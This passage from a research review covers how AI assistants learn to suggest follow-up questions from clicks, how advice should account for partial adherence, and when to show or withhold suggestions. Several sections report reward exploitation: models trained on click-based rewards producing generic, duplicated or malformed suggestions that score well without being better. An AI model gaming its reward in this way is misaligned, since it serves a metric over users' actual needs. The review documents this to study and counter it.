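ByteDance's researchers also looked at which suggestions scored well. After a user asked for ten questions about computers, "Make it more specific to a particular type of computer" scored 3.34, while "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?" scored 0.14. For another request, replacing "specific" with "concrete" in "Make it more specific" cut the score from 2.34 to 1.22. "Make it more engaging" scored above zero after the request about computers, a request for a definition of honesty for first-graders, and one about an oath in Tagalog. The researchers think these scoring patterns reflect real patterns in what users click. But a system that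 maximised the score could learn to offer "Make it more engaging" to everyone.

### Reinforcement learning and reward exploitation

In the last stage, the Cici model writes ten sets of suggestions for the same conversation, and software scores each set. Training then makes the sets that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.

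Because the reward model has such exploitable habits, the researchers combined its score with several others in a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

The parts of this composite reward are:

- the Gaussian reward model's mean score, with a deduction for uncertainty
- the score from Skywork, an existing general-purpose reward model
- a pass or fail from a language model that checks the suggestion against written criteria
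- rules that require exactly three suggestions, in the user's language, with little overlap and preferably no more than 12 words each, and that require the model to suggest nothing in unsafe conversations
- a penalty for text unlike the reference model's

The reference model is the one that wrote the suggestions on which the reward model trained. The penalty uses *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

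perplexity(*s*) = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *π_ref*(*s*ₜ) )

Here *n* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in suggestion *s*, and *π_ref*(*s*ₜ) is the probability the reference model assigns to token *t*, given the conversation and the tokens before it. High perplexity means the reference model would be very unlikely to generate the suggestion. In that case, the reward model probably wasn't trained on anything similar, so its score is unreliable.

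The researchers first used logistic regression to find weights that scored clicked suggestions above ignored ones. They then adjusted the weights by hand, raising the weight of any part that fell during training and lowering the weight of any part that dominated the total. The final weights therefore depend on the researchers' judgement as well as on clicks.

The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and counted the useful suggestions in 100 test conversations, with three suggestions in each. The full system produced 80 more useful suggestions than the prompted version. Without the perplexity penalty, the gain fell to 40, and the model sometimes wrote malformed text that earned a high reward without suggesting anything sensible. Fine-tuning alone had already produced a gain of 39, so reinforcement learning without the penalty added only one more useful suggestion. The gain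 fell to 44 without the Gaussian reward model, 59 without Skywork's score, and 62 without the diversity rule.

ByteDance then ran a seven-day A/B test in which each version served 5% of Cici's users. The full system raised CTR by 34.0% over prompting. Fine-tuning alone, without the reward model, raised it by 24.7%, almost three-quarters of that gain. Another method took less compute: the fine-tuned model wrote 50 candidates per conversation, and the researchers used the reward model to pick the three best for further training. This raised CTR by 30.4% over prompting. Reinforcement learning with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model raised it by 31.2%. The Gaussian version's lead over Bradley–Terry is small enough that one week of data is weak evidence of how well it would last.

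### Clicks and predicted clicks

ByteDance trained a reward model on pairs of clicked and ignored suggestions, then trained its final model using the reward model's scores rather than the individual pairs. Experiments by Min and colleagues at Baidu suggest that this intermediate step is important.

The study compared several training methods on two kinds of suggestion: three follow-up questions after an answer, and about eight short requests for improving a piece of writing, such as "more elegant". One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of outputs and makes the better output in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Users' clicks determined which output was better in one condition, and a separate model's predictions of click-through rate (CTR) determined it in the other. The table shows the change in CTR relative to a model trained without click data.

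| Training method | Follow-up questions, raw clicks | Follow-up questions, predicted CTR | Writing requests, raw clicks | Writing requests, predicted CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +4.6% | +19.4% | +0.8% | +4.5% |
| KTO | −1.6% | +30.8% | −1.7% | +7.6% |
| SimPO | −1.7% | +33.0% | +1.9% | +17.0% |
| DPO | −1.4% | +60.2% | +1.5% | +25.5% |

DPO and two related preference methods, KTO and SimPO, all lowered click-through rate (CTR) for follow-up questions when they learned from raw clicks. Fine-tuning on raw clicks raised it slightly, and results for writing requests were mixed. Training on predicted CTR did better than training on raw clicks in every comparison, usually by a wide margin.

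A system can learn more from a prediction based on clicks than from the clicks themselves, because each click is mostly noise. Suppose customers click "Update my card" 12% of the time and "Talk to a person" 10% of the time, and that the two clicks are independent. Among customers who click exactly one of them, only 55% choose "Update my card", so 45% of the pairs in a raw log rank the two suggestions in the wrong order. A predictor trained on two weeks of logs averages over many similar cases, and much of the noise cancels out. Baidu's predictor also receives each suggestion's position in the list, so it can separate the effect of position from the effect of the wording without discarding data as ByteDance did.

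The predictor also meant that Baidu could have the language model write many lists for a conversation, then pair one of the highest-scoring lists with one of the lowest-scoring. In a raw log, each user sees only one list, and the difference between a clicked list and an ignored one may be trivial. Non-clicks are especially hard to interpret, because a user may ignore a good suggestion after getting everything they needed from the answer. This probably explains why fine-tuning, which learns only from clicked lists, worked better with raw clicks than the methods that also train the model to make ignored lists less likely.

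Higher CTR came at the expense of variety. On a diversity scale up to 100, scored by the language model GPT-4o, follow-up questions fell from 85.6 to 65.7 under DPO with predicted CTR, and writing requests fell from 81.4 to 59.4. Popular suggestions tend to follow similar patterns. The method also scored a list by adding up the predicted CTR of its suggestions:

*r(Y)* = *p̂(q₁)* + *p̂(q₂)* + … + *p̂(q_N)*

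In their earlier work, Min and colleagues found that picking lists by predicted CTR produced near-identical suggestions. If "Update my card" has the highest predicted CTR, the easiest way to get a high total is to include it three times in slightly different words. The predictor takes earlier suggestions in the list into account, so it could lower the score of a repeat, but it evidently didn't lower it enough. It also favoured longer suggestions. These are milder forms of the reward exploitation seen at ByteDance, where the score also rose without the suggestions getting better.

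To restore diversity, Baidu added training pairs in which both lists had similar predicted CTR but one was clearly more varied, and taught the model to prefer the varied one. The complete method brought diversity back up to 86.0 for follow-up questions while raising CTR by 70.4%. Without the diversity pairs, CTR also fell slightly, presumably because three different suggestions are more likely to include one the user wants.

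The complete method also retrained the predictor as the language model changed. It gave more weight to logged suggestions that the current model would be likely to write and less to those it would no longer write. Over several rounds, the CTR gain for follow-up questions rose from 63.1% to 70.5%, compared with 64.1% when the predictor stayed the same. Progress stopped after about three rounds. Reweighting old clicks can't show how users would respond to suggestions that no user has seen.

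All this requires a lot of data. Sun and colleagues, who reward quality instead of clicks in their shopping assistant, note that Baidu's method used more than 20 million interaction records, far more than a new product usually has.

### What systems added in 2026

Systems from 2026 keep the same stages but refine what the model learns from each list and each click. In September, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment*, described a system from the part of Alibaba that develops the Qwen language models. Ordinary GRPO gives a whole list of suggestions one reward, so a poor third suggestion gets the same encouragement as the two good ones beside it. Liu and colleagues reward each suggestion separately:

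*r* = 0.6 × rubric + 0.4 × predicted CTR

A language model checks each suggestion against a list of rules, such as being relevant and up to date. The rubric score is 1 if the suggestion passes every rule and 0 otherwise. The checklist is meant to stop the model that writes the suggestions from exploiting superficial patterns in the CTR predictor. When the researchers removed the checklist, the share of suggestions that passed a similar check by three language models fell from 88% to 62%.

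Liu and colleagues rewarded variety across the whole list of suggestions. They had a language model list the different things each user might want, then rewarded suggestion lists that covered more of them. A measure of word overlap would treat "How to learn Python" and "Python tutorials" as varied because they share only one word, even though they express the same wish. Without the reward, coverage fell from 91% to 71%, while the word-overlap measure improved very slightly.

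Their one-week A/B test had much the same stages as ByteDance's. The figures are gains in CTR over a prompted model:

| Stage | *From Clicks to Preference* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +24.7% | +27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, simpler version | +31.2% | +43.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, full method | +34.0% | +48.2% |

The products and prompts differ, so the columns don't show which company has the better system. In both systems, fine-tuning produced more than half of the total gain, and the newest component added only a few points. Rewarding suggestions separately raised CTR by 3.25% relative to ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CTR is a stand-in for user satisfaction and task completion, neither of which they measured.

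ByteDance has extended the approach to the moment before a conversation begins, when there is no question or answer to work from. In *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that about 20% of users open the company's assistant and leave without typing anything. Their system uses summaries of a user's past sessions to pick the topics the user seems most likely to return to, then writes opening questions about them. Its reward is based on both whether the user clicks and how much conversation follows. Plain DPO again reduced variety, cutting one measure of it from 29.0 to 12.9. Training on pairs that differed in diversity brought the measure back to 28.8.

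In a live test lasting more than a month, the system raised the click-through rate by 9.4%. The abstract gives 94.25%, but the results table shows that this figure is in thousandths. The rate at which users started a conversation rose by only 0.13%. Clicks on opening questions may lead to only a small share of all conversations, or many of the people who clicked may have been about to type something anyway. Either way, the rise in click-through rate greatly overstates how many more people started a conversation because of the system.

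*ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the assistant on OPPO phones, where a suggestion can trigger an action directly. When a user asks why their phone is slow, the system can suggest "Clear device cache", which the phone then does. The system retrieves actions the phone can perform instead of questions people have asked. It selects the actions most relevant to the conversation from a list of 708 and gives them to a language model, which writes the suggestions.

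Luo and colleagues also weighted clicks and non-clicks according to how often each user clicks. Three-quarters of OPPO's users have a CTR of 7% or less. A click from one of them probably means the suggestion was a very good match, but a non-click may only mean that they rarely click on anything. The system therefore gives extra weight to clicks from people who seldom click and to non-clicks from people who often do. In an A/B test in April 2026, CTR rose from 30.95% with the untrained model to 31.98% with this weighting. KTO on unweighted clicks reached 31.67%, so raw clicks helped here, unlike in Baidu's test with follow-up questions. The share of suggestions that a language model judged relevant fell from 97.1% to 95.7%.

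Luo and colleagues also gave extra weight to clicks on suggestions that trigger a phone action, such as clearing the cache. They gave no weight to lists that included such a suggestion but got no clicks, so the model learns nothing from users who ignored those lists. They made both changes to keep the model from favoring safe, general questions.

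## How should a system advise someone who may not follow the advice?

The best plan for a user who follows every step can be bad advice for one who may stop halfway. Click data doesn't reveal this problem, because a click on the first step counts as a success even if the user would have been better off never starting. A system therefore needs to account for how likely the user is to follow each step, and sometimes it should suggest something less ambitious or suggest nothing.

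Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) analyse this problem mathematically in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. Their central quantity is adherence, *θ*, the probability that a person follows the suggested step. Adherence can be low even at work. They cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. But overriding isn't always a mistake. Workers in Alibaba's warehouses sometimes fitted an order into a smaller box than the algorithm recommended, because the algorithm didn't account for items that fold.

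### A plan that is costly to abandon

Suppose the payment for a customer's monthly subscription has failed. The usual course is to leave the old card on file and let the company try it again, which is worth 5 on some scale of benefit to the customer. A better plan is to remove the old card and then add a new one, which is worth 10 if the customer completes both steps. If the customer stops after removing the old card, the company has nothing to charge and the subscription lapses, which is worth 0.

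If the customer follows each suggestion with probability *θ*, independently each time, the expected value of recommending the plan is:

*θ* · 10*θ* + (1 − *θ*) · 5

The customer removes the old card with probability *θ*. If they do, they add a new one with probability *θ*, so this branch is worth 10*θ* on average. With probability 1 − *θ*, they ignore the first suggestion and carry on as usual, which is worth 5. The overall average is above 5 only when *θ* exceeds 0.5.

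| Adherence *θ* | Recommend the two-step plan | Offer both steps as one form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.40 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.80 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At *θ* = 0.4, 16% of customers complete the plan, 24% lose their subscription and 60% ignore the advice. The value falls as adherence rises from *θ* = 0.10 to 0.25, because most of the extra customers who start the plan don't finish it.

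In the last column, the company puts both steps on one form, so the old card stays on file until the customer enters a new one. Because nobody can stop halfway, the advice is worth giving at any level of adherence above zero. Redesigning the steps may therefore help more than predicting who will follow the advice.

Adherence may also differ between the two steps, with *θ*₁ for the first and *θ*₂ for the second. The plan is then worth recommending only when *θ*₂ exceeds 0.5, whatever the value of *θ*₁. The first step's adherence only affects how much customers gain or lose overall. A high click-through rate on "Remove old card" doesn't justify continuing to show it if few of the people who click go on to add a new card.

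### The general result

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove their results for a Markov decision process, the framework behind *Q*, in which the current situation and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by *γ*.

The baseline policy, *π*_base, describes what the person does without advice, and *π*_alg is the policy the system recommends. The person carries out a mixture of the two:

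*π*_eff = *θ* · *π*_alg + (1 − *θ*) · *π*_base

This gives a simple form to the term *P(h | s, a)* in the earlier formula for *Q*. The person takes the suggested step with probability *θ*, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If the baseline always picks the same action in a given situation, the best advice solves:

*V(s)* = max over *a* of [ *θ* · *Q(s, a)* + (1 − *θ*) · *Q(s, π*_base*(s))* ]

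where *Q(s, a)* = E[ *r* + *γV(s′)* ]. The system can choose only the action in the first term. Adherence affects that choice through *V(s′)*, the value of the next situation, which is lower if the person is likely to go wrong there. In the subscription example, removing the old card is worth 10*θ* rather than 10, because the customer may not add a new one.

The main theorems assume finite numbers of situations and actions, a known baseline policy, and the same *θ* in every situation. Under these conditions:

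- For any *θ* strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount *M*, there is a decision process in which recommending the best policy for perfect adherence leaves the person at least *M* worse off than their baseline.
- The best advice for the true *θ* is never worse than the baseline, and its value never falls as *θ* rises.
- The best advice changes in jumps as *θ* changes. The best policy for perfect adherence remains the best advice for every *θ* above some threshold below 1.
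- If an action affects only the immediate reward, and not which situation comes next, the best advice is the same for every *θ*.

The last result explains why partial adherence is harmless for many single suggestions. If a customer loses nothing by ignoring a help article, low adherence reduces the benefit of suggesting it but doesn't make another article a better choice. Partial adherence becomes a problem when following one suggestion leads people into a situation they handle badly on their own.

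Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of a doctor who starts a new treatment they are not used to prescribing. In a model with this structure, five situations and a discount of 0.5, recommending the best policy does worse than the doctor's usual practice unless the doctor follows the advice more than 95% of the time.

Their larger simulations show smaller losses. For a machine that wears out, ignoring adherence lost up to 13.3% of the achievable return when the operator's habit was never to repair it. In a simplified drug-dosing problem, the loss reached 6.5% if the baseline was always a low dose, but was close to zero if the baseline was always a high dose. A system designer therefore needs to know what people do when they don't follow the advice, as well as how often they follow it (*θ*).

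### Who makes up the average

An average adherence of 0.4 can describe two different groups of customers. In the calculation above, every customer decides afresh at each step, and recommending the plan is worth 4.6. If instead 40% of customers follow all advice and 60% follow none, nobody abandons the plan halfway. Recommending it is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, which reverses the recommendation.

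Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that their formula is exact when decisions to follow advice vary randomly around *θ*, independently over time. They also prove that it gives the best advice for the worst case, where adherence can be anywhere from *θ* to 1 and always takes the least favourable value. Their equivalence results do not cover people whose random tendency to follow advice persists over time, like the all-or-nothing customers. This seems a serious gap for consumer products, where some people probably click on most suggestions and others on almost none. A company can check which case better fits its customers by counting how many of those who took the first step also took the second.

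If *θ* is uncertain but has a known range, they show that a cautious system should plan for the lowest value. In the subscription example, if the range is 0.4 to 0.8, the system would recommend the usual course. This recommendation guarantees a value of 5, but gives up the 7.4 that the plan would be worth if adherence were 0.8. The rule is better suited to choosing a drug dose than to choosing between two help articles.

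### Learning adherence from experience

Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, remove the need to know *θ* in advance. Their system starts with an estimate and updates it after each recommendation:

new *θ* = ( *n* · old *θ* + *y* ) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of earlier recommendations, and *y* is 1 if the person followed the latest one and 0 if they didn't. If someone has followed 4 of 10 recommendations and then follows the next, the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.45. At the same time, the system uses Q-learning to estimate the value of each action. Faros and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the right values if rewards are bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

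The proof also requires *θ* to be constant and the baseline policy to be known and deterministic. Without a known baseline, the system can't tell whether a person followed the advice or did what they would have done anyway. Even with one, a recommendation that matches the person's habit provides no information about adherence.

### The option to say nothing

A system can avoid changing what someone does by recommending their usual course, but they still have to read the recommendation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, therefore include the option of giving no advice, which they call "defer". They also let adherence vary with the situation and the action, and charge a fixed penalty *β* for each piece of advice:

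adjusted reward = *r* − *β* if the system advises, and *r* if it defers

In the subscription example with *θ* = 0.8, the plan gains 2.4 over the usual course. The system always gives the first suggestion and gives the second only to the 80% of customers who follow the first, so it makes 1.8 suggestions on average. With a penalty of 1 per suggestion, the net gain is 0.6 and the advice is still worthwhile. With a penalty of 2, the total penalty of 3.6 exceeds the gain, so the system should make no suggestions.

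Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy with this penalty gives advice only when advising now, and as well as possible from then on, would gain at least *β* over leaving the person alone for the rest of the task. They also describe a version in which the user limits the amount of advice, for example to three pieces per session, since few users could name a suitable *β*.

One of their algorithms learns adherence by first assuming that people always follow advice. It recommends whatever would be best under that assumption, observes the result and lowers its estimate of adherence, *θ*, where people don't comply. This works because the best achievable reward never falls as adherence rises, so an optimistic estimate of *θ* also gives an optimistic estimate of the reward. The algorithm therefore keeps testing promising advice until it has enough data to rule it out.

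The tests used simulated players of a game like Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird past walls to collect stars. One simulated player always went for stars, and the other always avoided walls. With *β* = 0.3, the system advised each player mainly where that player's habit was a poor fit. It hardly advised the star collector in the opening stretch, which had almost no walls, and mostly left the wall avoider alone in the stretch that was nearly all walls. The simulated players ignored most kinds of advice 10% of the time and one aggressive move 30% of the time, but they never tired of being advised.

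Chen and colleagues also define adherence differently, as the total probability that the person takes the advised action, including people who would have taken it without advice. In their model, an adherence of 0.9 could mean that the advice changed almost everyone's behaviour or almost nobody's. This makes it risky to apply an adherence figure from one paper or product to another.

### Adherence after bad advice

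These methods all assume that the quality of earlier advice doesn't affect whether people follow the next piece. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this. In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, this was the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

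The researchers tracked how often participants adopted the model's answer after initially disagreeing with it. Between the first conversation and the fourth, the rate rose from 80% to 95% with the model that was always right. It fell from 77% to 54% with the model that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% with the one that was always wrong. These figures measure persuasion in a quiz, so they don't predict how many people will follow a suggestion on a button, but they do show that three errors can change adherence enough to matter. In the subscription example, a fall from 0.56 to 0.35 would take the plan from slightly better than the usual course, at 5.3, to clearly worse, at 4.5.

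People adjusted how often they followed the advice only when they found out about its errors. Across the versions without feedback, participants adopted a consistently wrong model's answers 48% of the time and a consistently right model's answers 38% of the time, so over-reliance can persist. A customer whose subscription lapses will discover the mistake, but one who pays an unnecessary fee may not. A low and falling *θ* is therefore a useful warning of bad advice, but a high and steady *θ* is only weak evidence that the advice is good.

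Staying silent can affect trust too. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) models a system that advises workers about their health. After a recommendation, trust rises if the resulting loss of health is above a set threshold and falls if it is below. When the system has said nothing, trust rises if the loss stays below the threshold and falls if it doesn't. These rules are assumptions, not derived from workers' behaviour, but it is plausible that people would be less willing to listen to a system that had kept quiet before something went wrong.

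In principle, designers could include trust as part of the situation *s*, so that the system sometimes withholds a suggestion with a small expected benefit to make the user more likely to follow a more important one later. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet doubt that this is practical for complex problems. They conjecture that the calculations would be intractable, and warn that any assumed rule for how trust changes may be wrong. They suggest continually re-estimating adherence from recent behaviour instead, though this would detect a decline in trust only after bad advice has caused it.

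Other advisers also affect adherence. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser who must make one recommendation without knowing whether the person will also consult their own AI. The adviser would usually recommend different things in the two cases, so it compromises and accepts some loss. That loss grows as the person trusts their own AI more relative to the adviser. It disappears if the adviser knows whether the person will consult the AI, because it can then adjust its recommendation exactly.

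### The cost of interruption

Chen and colleagues take the penalty *β* as given. A much older approach estimates the penalty for a suggestion from its effect on the person's time and attention. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft system that read an incoming email and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help.

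Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes: the system acts or doesn't, and the user wants help or doesn't. The system should act when its expected utility from acting is higher:

*p* · *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, unwanted) > *p* · *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(wait, unwanted)

Rearranging this gives a threshold:

*p** = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

*C* is the loss from acting when the user doesn't want help, and *B* is the benefit of acting when they do. Suppose a suggestion takes 5 seconds to read and a helpful one saves 30. An unhelpful suggestion then wastes 5 seconds (*C*), and a helpful one saves a net 25 (*B*). The threshold is 5 / (5 + 25), so the system should show the suggestion only when the chance of helping exceeds one in six.

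The threshold depends on the person's circumstances. If the suggestion arrives while they are concentrating, and they need 15 seconds to read it and recover their train of thought, it needs a better than even chance of helping. This would explain why the programmers studied by Kuo and colleagues dismissed most of the suggestions that arrived in the middle of a task. The threshold can be lower when the person is in a hurry, because failing to offer help they need then does more harm.

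Horvitz also considered a third option, which is to ask whether the user wants help. Suppose a short question takes 2 seconds to answer, and the system shows the suggestion only if the user says yes. Asking then gains 23 seconds if the suggestion would help and loses 2 if it wouldn't. The best choice depends on *p* as follows:

- below 8%, do nothing
- between 8% and 60%, ask
- above 60%, show the suggestion immediately

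Asking is the best choice in a wide range of cases because a short question takes much less effort to dismiss than a full suggestion. The calculation assumes that people know whether the suggestion would help them, but a customer who doesn't know why the payment failed may decline the explanation they need.

An offer the user would welcome can still come too early. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on an email before opening the calendar themselves. They generally took longer over longer messages, though the time levelled off for very long ones. LookOut used this relationship to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading. A chatbot could likewise hold back its suggested questions until the user has had time to read the answer.

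### When to show code suggestions

Code editors provide the best data on timing, because they can make a suggestion at almost every pause and record whether the programmer accepts it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, applied Horvitz's approach to the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which offered code in faint text whenever the programmer stopped typing. Horvitz was one of the authors. Their measure of a suggestion's value was the time it saves:

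time saved = time to write the code unaided − expected time with the suggestion − waiting time

The expected time with the suggestion includes checking it, then either editing it after accepting or writing the code after rejecting it. If writing after a rejection takes longer than editing after an acceptance, the system should hide any suggestion whose probability of acceptance is below:

*P** = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after rejection − editing time after acceptance)

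With 5 seconds of checking, no waiting and 30 seconds saved by accepting, this is again one in six.

The researchers could not measure most of these quantities well. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so they instead predicted whether the programmer would accept a suggestion. They first tried to do this with a model that used only the surrounding code, which avoids the delay and expense of generating a suggestion nobody will see. A programmer who has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row, for example, will probably reject the next one. When that prediction was uncertain, Copilot would generate the suggestion and the researchers would use a second model to decide whether to show it.

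Mozannar and colleagues tested this method on records of 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers. It could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, of which 95% would have been rejected. Hiding them would have raised the acceptance rate by 7.2%. Because the test was retrospective, it couldn't show whether programmers would have finished sooner. GitHub later built a minimal version of the method into Copilot.

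In a smaller dataset from an earlier study, 21 programmers had labelled what they were doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared, such as thinking about their code or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. This suggests that acceptance depends heavily on what the programmer is doing at the time, most of which an editor can't see.

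The code editor Cursor built the decision to stay silent into the model that writes the suggestions. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company trained Tab, a feature that predicts the programmer's next edit. In simplified form, the training reward was:

- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
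- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the probability of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. In Horvitz's terms, the company chose to treat an unwanted suggestion as doing a third as much harm as an accepted one does good. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

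This kind of training needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, because an older model would have made different ones. Cursor therefore released updated versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy each one and collect data for the next training step. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so even a short period produced plenty of data.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, but reject about 49 instead of 70. That is an improvement if rejected suggestions are distracting. The company's account doesn't include the time saved or the quality of the finished code.

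Acceptance is a weak measure of a suggestion's value. Mozannar and colleagues found that rewarding a system for acceptance when it chooses between suggestions can favour partial completions over complete code. GitHub later reported in *The road to better completions* that a heavy focus on acceptance in its own product can likewise favour many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore also began optimising for the number of suggested characters that programmers accept and keep. This measure is harder to inflate with trivial suggestions, but programmers can still keep code that contains a bug.

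### Help that nobody requested

An acceptance threshold doesn't measure whether showing a suggestion improves the person's decision. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate that directly. For each case *x*, they define the value of showing help as:

*VoI(x)* = expected error without help − expected error with help

The estimate of *VoI* uses decisions that some people made on a case without help and decisions that others made on the same case with help. The second group includes people who saw the help and ignored it, so the estimate accounts for partial adherence. If the system can help with only a fraction *B* of cases, the best policy is to choose those with the highest *VoI* and leave out any with a negative *VoI*, even if part of the budget goes unused.

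The researchers tested this on two tasks using recorded decisions. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the help was a model's prediction. They were right about 79% of the time without help and 76% with help on every email. Showing the prediction selectively, on at most 30% of emails, raised accuracy to about 81%. In the other task, people identified noisy images, and the help was a short list of likely answers. Accuracy was 77% without help, 85% with help on every image and 86% with selective help on at most 90% of images.

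A simpler policy showed help whenever a model's uncertainty about the case was high. On the emails, it never did better than showing no help. Help may not be useful in a difficult case, because it may be wrong there too. Many assistants probably use a similar policy, offering suggestions whenever the user seems stuck.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live studies with 545 participants in total, each of whom classified 20 items. For some participants, the learned policy chose when to show help, while others decided when to request it. Help was available for at most 6 or 14 items. Participants classified images correctly 80% of the time when the policy chose and 77% when they chose for themselves. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which is not a meaningful difference.

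Adherence may explain why the policy's advantage disappeared on emails. Participants followed 85% of the email predictions that appeared unrequested, compared with 96% of those they requested. On images, the rates were 91% and 93%, a difference that could be due to chance. If participants in the policy group had always accepted the model's prediction when it appeared, their accuracy on emails would have been 85%.

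The comparison doesn't prove that people resist advice because it is unrequested. The researchers compared the same emails in both groups, but participants who requested help on an email probably felt unsure about it and so were readier to accept an answer. The policy also showed help to people who had already made up their minds. Horvitz's option of asking first could separate these people from those who are unsure, though it would add a short question.

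## How can a suggestion be judged without counting clicks?

People can rate suggestions directly, but the result depends on the criterion. In 2020, Microsoft's search engine Bing showed suggested questions in a box called "People Also Ask", and its developers judged them by relevance, or whether they were on topic. Rosset, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Leading Conversational Search by Suggesting Useful Questions*, found that users didn't always prefer the more relevant suggestions. For example, "What is deep learning?" is relevant to a search for "transformer architecture", a design for neural networks, but anyone making that search probably knows the answer. Nearly all systems at the time already did well on relevance, so it barely distinguished them. The researchers also warned that relying only on users' online behaviour could favour "click-bait".

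### Usefulness at Bing

Rosset and colleagues proposed judging suggestions by usefulness, which is whether a suggestion leads the person to something of value for their next step. If someone searches for "best hair clippers", the question "What clippers do barbers use?" is useful because it gives them a practical way to choose. Judges gave each suggestion that wasn't useful one of five labels:

| Failure type | Search | Suggested question | Problem |
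|---|---|---|---|
| Misses intent | play Netflix movies on TV | How to play DVD videos on TV? | Someone who streams films may not own DVDs |
| Too specific | book cheap flights | What are some cheap airlines which fly to London? | Few of these people are going to London |
| Prequel | game of thrones S8 release date | What is Game of Thrones? | The person almost certainly knows |
| Duplicate of the search | heartburn remedies | What is good for heartburn relief? | The same pages would answer both |
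| Duplicate of the answer | jaundice in newborns | How to tell if your newborn has jaundice? | The answer at the top of the page already covers it |

Prequels and duplicates are usually on topic, so a test of relevance would miss them.

About 25 professional annotators labelled roughly 2,800 suggestions for 50 searches. At least five of them judged each suggestion, and the majority decided its label. Pairs of judges chose the same label only 53% of the time. Their kappa was 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is fairly low, probably because the judges had to guess what a stranger already knew and wanted. Using the majority label removes some of the noise, but the judges still weren't the people who made the searches.

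### Learning from search sessions

The researchers then trained a ranking model, DeepSuggest, to choose among questions that Bing had already retrieved. Three of its training tasks used familiar data: clicks, pairs of questions with very different click-through rates, and human relevance labels. In the fourth task, the model learned to predict a user's next search. People type these searches themselves, so they depend less on what Bing chose to show. Many sessions are a jumble of unrelated searches, so the researchers filtered them:

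1. They split each user's searches into sessions wherever there was a gap of 30 minutes, and removed searches that only looked for a particular site, such as "Facebook Login".
2. They kept sessions with at least three searches and at least one click on a result that seemed to satisfy the user.
3. They linked searches with similar intent, kept the largest linked group in each session and discarded the rest.
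4. They kept only sessions in which a written answer on the results page had satisfied at least one search, which suggests that the user wanted information.

The model had to pick the real last search in a session from among other searches that often follow the second-to-last one. Because the wrong options were common too, the model couldn't succeed just by choosing a popular search.

Judges found 43.4% of DeepSuggest's suggestions useful, compared with 32.0% for Bing's existing system. The study's best evidence for its warning about clicks comes from the same type of model trained only on clicks. Judges found 24.5% of that model's suggestions useful, and almost a third repeated the user's search, compared with 12.0% for the existing system. Users may click on better-worded versions of their own searches, and a model trained on clicks learns to offer more of them.

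It is less clear how much the search sessions helped. Adding them to a click-trained model raised the share of useful suggestions from 24.0% to 32.0%, which only matched the existing system. The rest of the gain came after the researchers also added the relevance labels and click-rate pairs. They didn't test those additions without the sessions, so the sessions may deserve less credit than the paper gives them.

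In a one-week A/B test, users clicked on DeepSuggest's questions 8.9% more often than on the existing system's when the questions were near the top of the page, and 6.4% more often when they were at the bottom. DeepSuggest's relevance score was only 0.5% higher, so usefulness predicted users' preference much better than relevance did.

### Quality as a product of three scores

Sun and colleagues turned the three faults that they wanted their shopping assistant to avoid into a score. Their system, QualEQS, uses a language model to score each suggestion on three criteria:

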